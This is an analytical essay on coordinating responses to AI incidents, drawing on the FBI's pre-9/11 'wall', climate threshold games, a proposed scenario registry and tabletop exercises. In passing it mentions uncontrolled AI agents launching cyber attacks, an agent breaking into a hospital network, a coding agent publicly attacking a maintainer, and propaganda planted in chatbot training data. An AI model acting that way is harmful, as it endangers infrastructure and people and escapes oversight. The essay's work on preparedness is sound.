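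The causes of an AI failure are also harder to trace. Turri (2026) notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that a system's behaviour depends on its data, its components and where it is deployed, and may not reveal why it failed. By contrast, investigators could give MCAS the same false reading again and expect the same command. Turri still recommends aviation as a model for reporting, with mandatory, centralised reports and an option to submit them anonymously. That seems sensible, because engineers can describe a failure honestly before anyone can explain it.

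### The wall before 11 September 2001

Unlike Boeing, which had something to gain from silence, the FBI staff looking for an al-Qaeda suspect in August 2001 all wanted to find him, but they still failed to work together.

In 1995 the US attorney general issued procedures on how intelligence investigators could share information with criminal prosecutors. They were meant to keep prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps to get around the legal requirements for criminal ones. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost at once. People in the FBI came to believe in a "wall" that blocked far more sharing than the procedures did.

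In late August 2001 an FBI analyst learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom the CIA had connected with al-Qaeda, was in the United States. She asked the New York office to look for him and marked the request as routine, which gave the office 30 days to start. A criminal investigator there, who was working on the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, wanted to join the search. She told him he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. He emailed back that "someday someone will die". On September 11, al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

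The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The rules allowed the investigator to search for al-Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with the investigator. A larger search might have found al-Mihdhar in time, though nobody can know.

Carlile's problem of interpretation explains this best, because the analyst and the investigator had read the same restrictions differently and had no easy way to settle the matter. Incentives probably made the misreading last, and this part of the case does fit the collective-action account. An agent who shared too much could damage his career, while one who shared too little usually faced no consequences, and the benefit of sharing went to the public.

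Lawyers at AI companies could make the same mistake with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act by treating doubtful cases as forbidden. A short written answer from a government lawyer within a day might help more than another information-sharing agreement.

AI coordination differs from the FBI case because no single authority can change the rules for OpenAI, CISA and the European Commission. The analyst and the investigator both worked for the FBI, under one attorney general, and Congress loosened the restrictions within weeks of the attacks. The FBI also had a name to search for, whereas a safety team may have only a pattern of behaviour that might recur in any copy of a model.

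Both inquiries also worked backwards from a disaster, which makes the important message easier to pick out than it was that August, when the New York office had other leads.

### Mengesha's argument for joint response

The collective-action account is central to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. He looks at the policies in which developers say what dangerous abilities they test for and what protections those abilities require. His argument runs roughly as follows:

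1. Prevention will sometimes fail, even if it is very good.
2. When it fails, several organisations must act together, because none controls every part of the response.
3. Developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention inside one company and say little about a joint response.
4. Developers will not fill this gap on their own, because they would bear much of the cost while the benefits spread widely.
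5. Organisations respond better together if they know beforehand what the others plan to do and why.
6. They should therefore show one another their plans before a crisis.

The events of 2026 have made the first two premises hard to dispute. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves most of the effort where the danger is extreme, but that additional effort may achieve more if it goes into response.

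His third premise was a fair description when he wrote, but it needs some updating. He grants that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear internal triggers, but he objects that each policy deals with one kind of hazard at a time. It might not cover, for example, a cyber attack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to write down their intended responses to defined scenarios, run drills and open a channel for reports from outsiders. But the practices are voluntary and each developer writes its own plan, so a hospital's plan could depend on a phone call that the developer's plan doesn't include.

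The fourth premise is plausible but too strong as a general rule. Developers have private reasons to prepare, since an incident can bring lawsuits and lost customers. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios the company runs preparedness exercises in which its teams work through different scenarios. But a company has less reason to pay for exercises that mainly benefit others, such as a hospital it has never dealt with, than for exercises that protect itself.

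The proposal depends on the remaining premise, the fifth. Mengesha supports it partly with experiments on climate cooperation, but these support it less than he suggests.

### The threshold experiments

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed games in which a group can avoid a disaster only if its members together contribute enough. In the version they published in 2012, ten students played together. Each had ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

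When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

Mengesha cites the follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of that range. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrower than a certain threshold, but almost never when it was wider.

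The payoffs of the 2012 game show where such a line comes from. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, and the pool has already reached that range. A player who adds a €1 chip gets €0.05 back, so the chip costs €0.95. It also reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to that player. A selfish player will therefore add the chip only if:

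$$\frac{15}{R} > 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad R < 15.8$$

If the range is 10 chips wide, the lower risk is worth €1.50 to the player, so it makes sense to contribute. If the range is 100 chips wide, it is worth only €0.15, and each player would rather someone else contributed. The group would still gain from the chip, because ten players would each get €0.15 in lower risk and €0.05 in cash, a total of €2 for a chip worth €1.

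Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when "the location or consequences" of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 results support this for the location but not for the consequences. He also attributes the collapse to players' uncertainty about how others will respond. But when the range of possible thresholds is wide, a selfish player would keep the chip even knowing what the others would do. The students had also exchanged pledges, a simple kind of plan, and still failed to cooperate.

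When players know the threshold, their choices depend heavily on what they expect the others to give. Nobody wants to give 15 chips if the rest will give 10, but a player who trusts the others to give 15 has good reason to do the same. Exchanging plans could therefore help a developer and CISA decide who calls the hospitals, since both can see when someone has done it. It would do much less to get competing developers to spend enough on safety when nobody knows how much is enough.

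Mengesha also cites a 1992 experiment that supports the same conclusion, in which Russell Cooper and colleagues let pairs of players send each other non-binding messages. When the main obstacle was the fear that the other player would choose a safer option, two-way messages reliably produced the best result. In a different game, which included a cooperative move that was tempting but not in either player's own interest, two-way messages did not reduce coordination failures.

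### A registry of "if-then" plans

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios needed changing.

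For example, an AI developer, CISA and a hospital might each file a plan for an AI agent breaking into the hospital's network. The developer plans to cut the agent's network access within an hour and call CISA. CISA plans to warn other hospitals within six hours, provided it knows which software the agent exploited. The hospital plans to disconnect the affected machines and wipe them. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but the developer has not promised to name the software, and the hospital may destroy the evidence everyone else needs. These problems are much easier to find by comparing the three plans beforehand than during an incident.

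The most obvious objection is still the amount of work. With 30 organisations and 20 scenarios, the registry would hold 600 plans, and checking all 435 pairs of organisations for every scenario would take 8,700 comparisons. The plans would also go out of date whenever a company reorganised or released a new kind of agent. Mengesha's answer is to begin with a small set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That is manageable, but the willing participants may well be the organisations that needed the least help.

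Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an attacker who read a filed plan could learn which alarm makes a developer switch off a service and set it off on purpose. Competitors could also learn from the plan, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies value vagueness when they negotiate with regulators. He would publish the scenarios widely but restrict the plans to the relevant organisations and the authority. This would keep out casual readers, but a hospital that cannot see the developer's plan must rely on the authority to notice the missing phone call.

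A company could also file an impressive plan that it has neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha wants to back the promises with money, for example through a bond that the company forfeits if it fails to act when its own trigger occurs. Good plans could also earn lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. But a company with a bond at stake would have a reason to write triggers that almost never occur, and somebody would have to rule on disputed cases. Unannounced drills would be a fairer test of such promises, because they show whether anyone responds.

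Mengesha responds to the general criticism that his scheme is weak by arguing that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later. This is persuasive as long as nobody mistakes the filed plans for readiness, a danger he recognises. His precedents also rely on more than openness. The International Health Regulations, which he cites several times, legally bind countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks, and he notes that countries' practical capacity has still lagged behind their commitments.

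### What joint exercises have tested

Regular exercises are the part of Mengesha's proposal that governments and companies have already tried. In June 2024 CISA held what it called the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met at a Microsoft building in Virginia and spent four hours on a simulated attack, according to CISA's press release. The participants included people from the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and four allied countries sent observers, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation.

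A second exercise that September tried out a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. CISA's account lists the aims of both exercises, such as examining how companies respond to a multistage incident. It gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft helped participants respond better.

Both exercises dealt with cybersecurity, which leaves out many AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI failures between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Most of those systems were much simpler than current agents, so the percentage may have changed. Brennen's organisation, In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays on failures without an attacker. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos just as officials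 need to know whether a politically explosive video is real.

RAND has run far more exercises than any other organisation mentioned here, though for a different purpose. By October 2025 its staff had held 52 sessions on nine crisis scenarios, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyber attack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Before that, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI agent. They also wanted a detailed plan that they believed the government did not have.

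*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe developed them with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model that the government had backed. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about the model's risks.

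These findings fit Carlile's and Vaughan's accounts quite well, because officials disagreed about what the same facts meant and the people with the best information worked for someone else. But the exercises cast participants as ministers and presidential advisers, so they would probably not reveal weaknesses at lower levels. The warning about Medicare, for example, got stuck in an ordinary inbox several levels below anyone who would attend a cabinet meeting.

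Researchers have also tested proposed thresholds on past incidents, rather than in exercises with players. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies a set of criteria to ten recorded incidents. Under these criteria, a Russian-linked campaign to plant propaganda in chatbots' training data would be escalated, but a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer would only prompt an alert. This shows how the criteria sort cases whose details are already known, but staff in a real crisis would have to apply them with incomplete information and while consulting lawyers.

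None of these published accounts appears to report a measured improvement in coordination. RAND designed its sessions to bring out the issues, abilities and plans that participants thought important, and dedicated notetakers recorded the discussion. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but no number of sessions can show that taking part makes an organisation faster or better at solving them. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed operationally tested playbooks among the things the field needed to produce.

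Some assessments don't measure performance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its criteria whether emergency exercises on AI have taken place since 2024, which a government could meet with a single exercise, even if it went badly. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on cyber attacks in general, argues that agencies and companies need shared criteria for judging exercises, because a completed assessment does not prove that their defences and procedures will work together.

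*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests some useful measures, including how quickly participants identify which alarms matter, how long an intruder stays in a system and how good the resulting disclosures are. This is still a plan, with no results yet.

It would not be very difficult to test Mengesha's fifth premise directly. Organisers could form 20 teams, each with people from a developer, a hospital and a security agency, and let ten teams chosen at random exchange their response plans beforehand. All 20 would then face the same incident, and the organisers would record how long each hospital took to learn that an AI agent was responsible. Using separate teams matters because a team that repeated the exercise might do better just by remembering the scenario.

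### Paying for readiness and learning from failure

If preparation is partly a public good, governments are the natural funders. Egan and colleagues argue that the US government needs to know what AI systems can do, change policy quickly and respond well to incidents. They recommend regular exercises with companies and non-profits, and want AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks because those companies will often notice an incident first.

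They also estimate that the American testing centre's share of the work would cost $59.2 million a year, compared with its budget of $10 million. The larger budget would pay for 100 staff. Ten of them would work only on keeping in touch with companies, other agencies and foreign governments, at a cost of $3.42 million, less than 6% of the total. Their main job would be the translating that Carlile recommends. The estimate doesn't show that ten is the right number, but an agency without any such staff has to ask its evaluators to do this work in their spare time.

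Egan and colleagues also want a permanent board to investigate serious AI incidents. They would model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together up to 20 officials and company experts. After Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. In April 2024, the board reported that "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" had let the hackers succeed, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

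The board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it could not demand evidence. Companies became reluctant to help when it began examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues would give the new board full-time members, subpoena power and legal protection for companies that cooperate. Subpoenas would have helped with the telephone companies, which had information they did not want to share. They would be less useful in a case like the FBI's, where people withheld information because they had misunderstood a rule. An investigator would learn more there by asking them what they thought the rule said.
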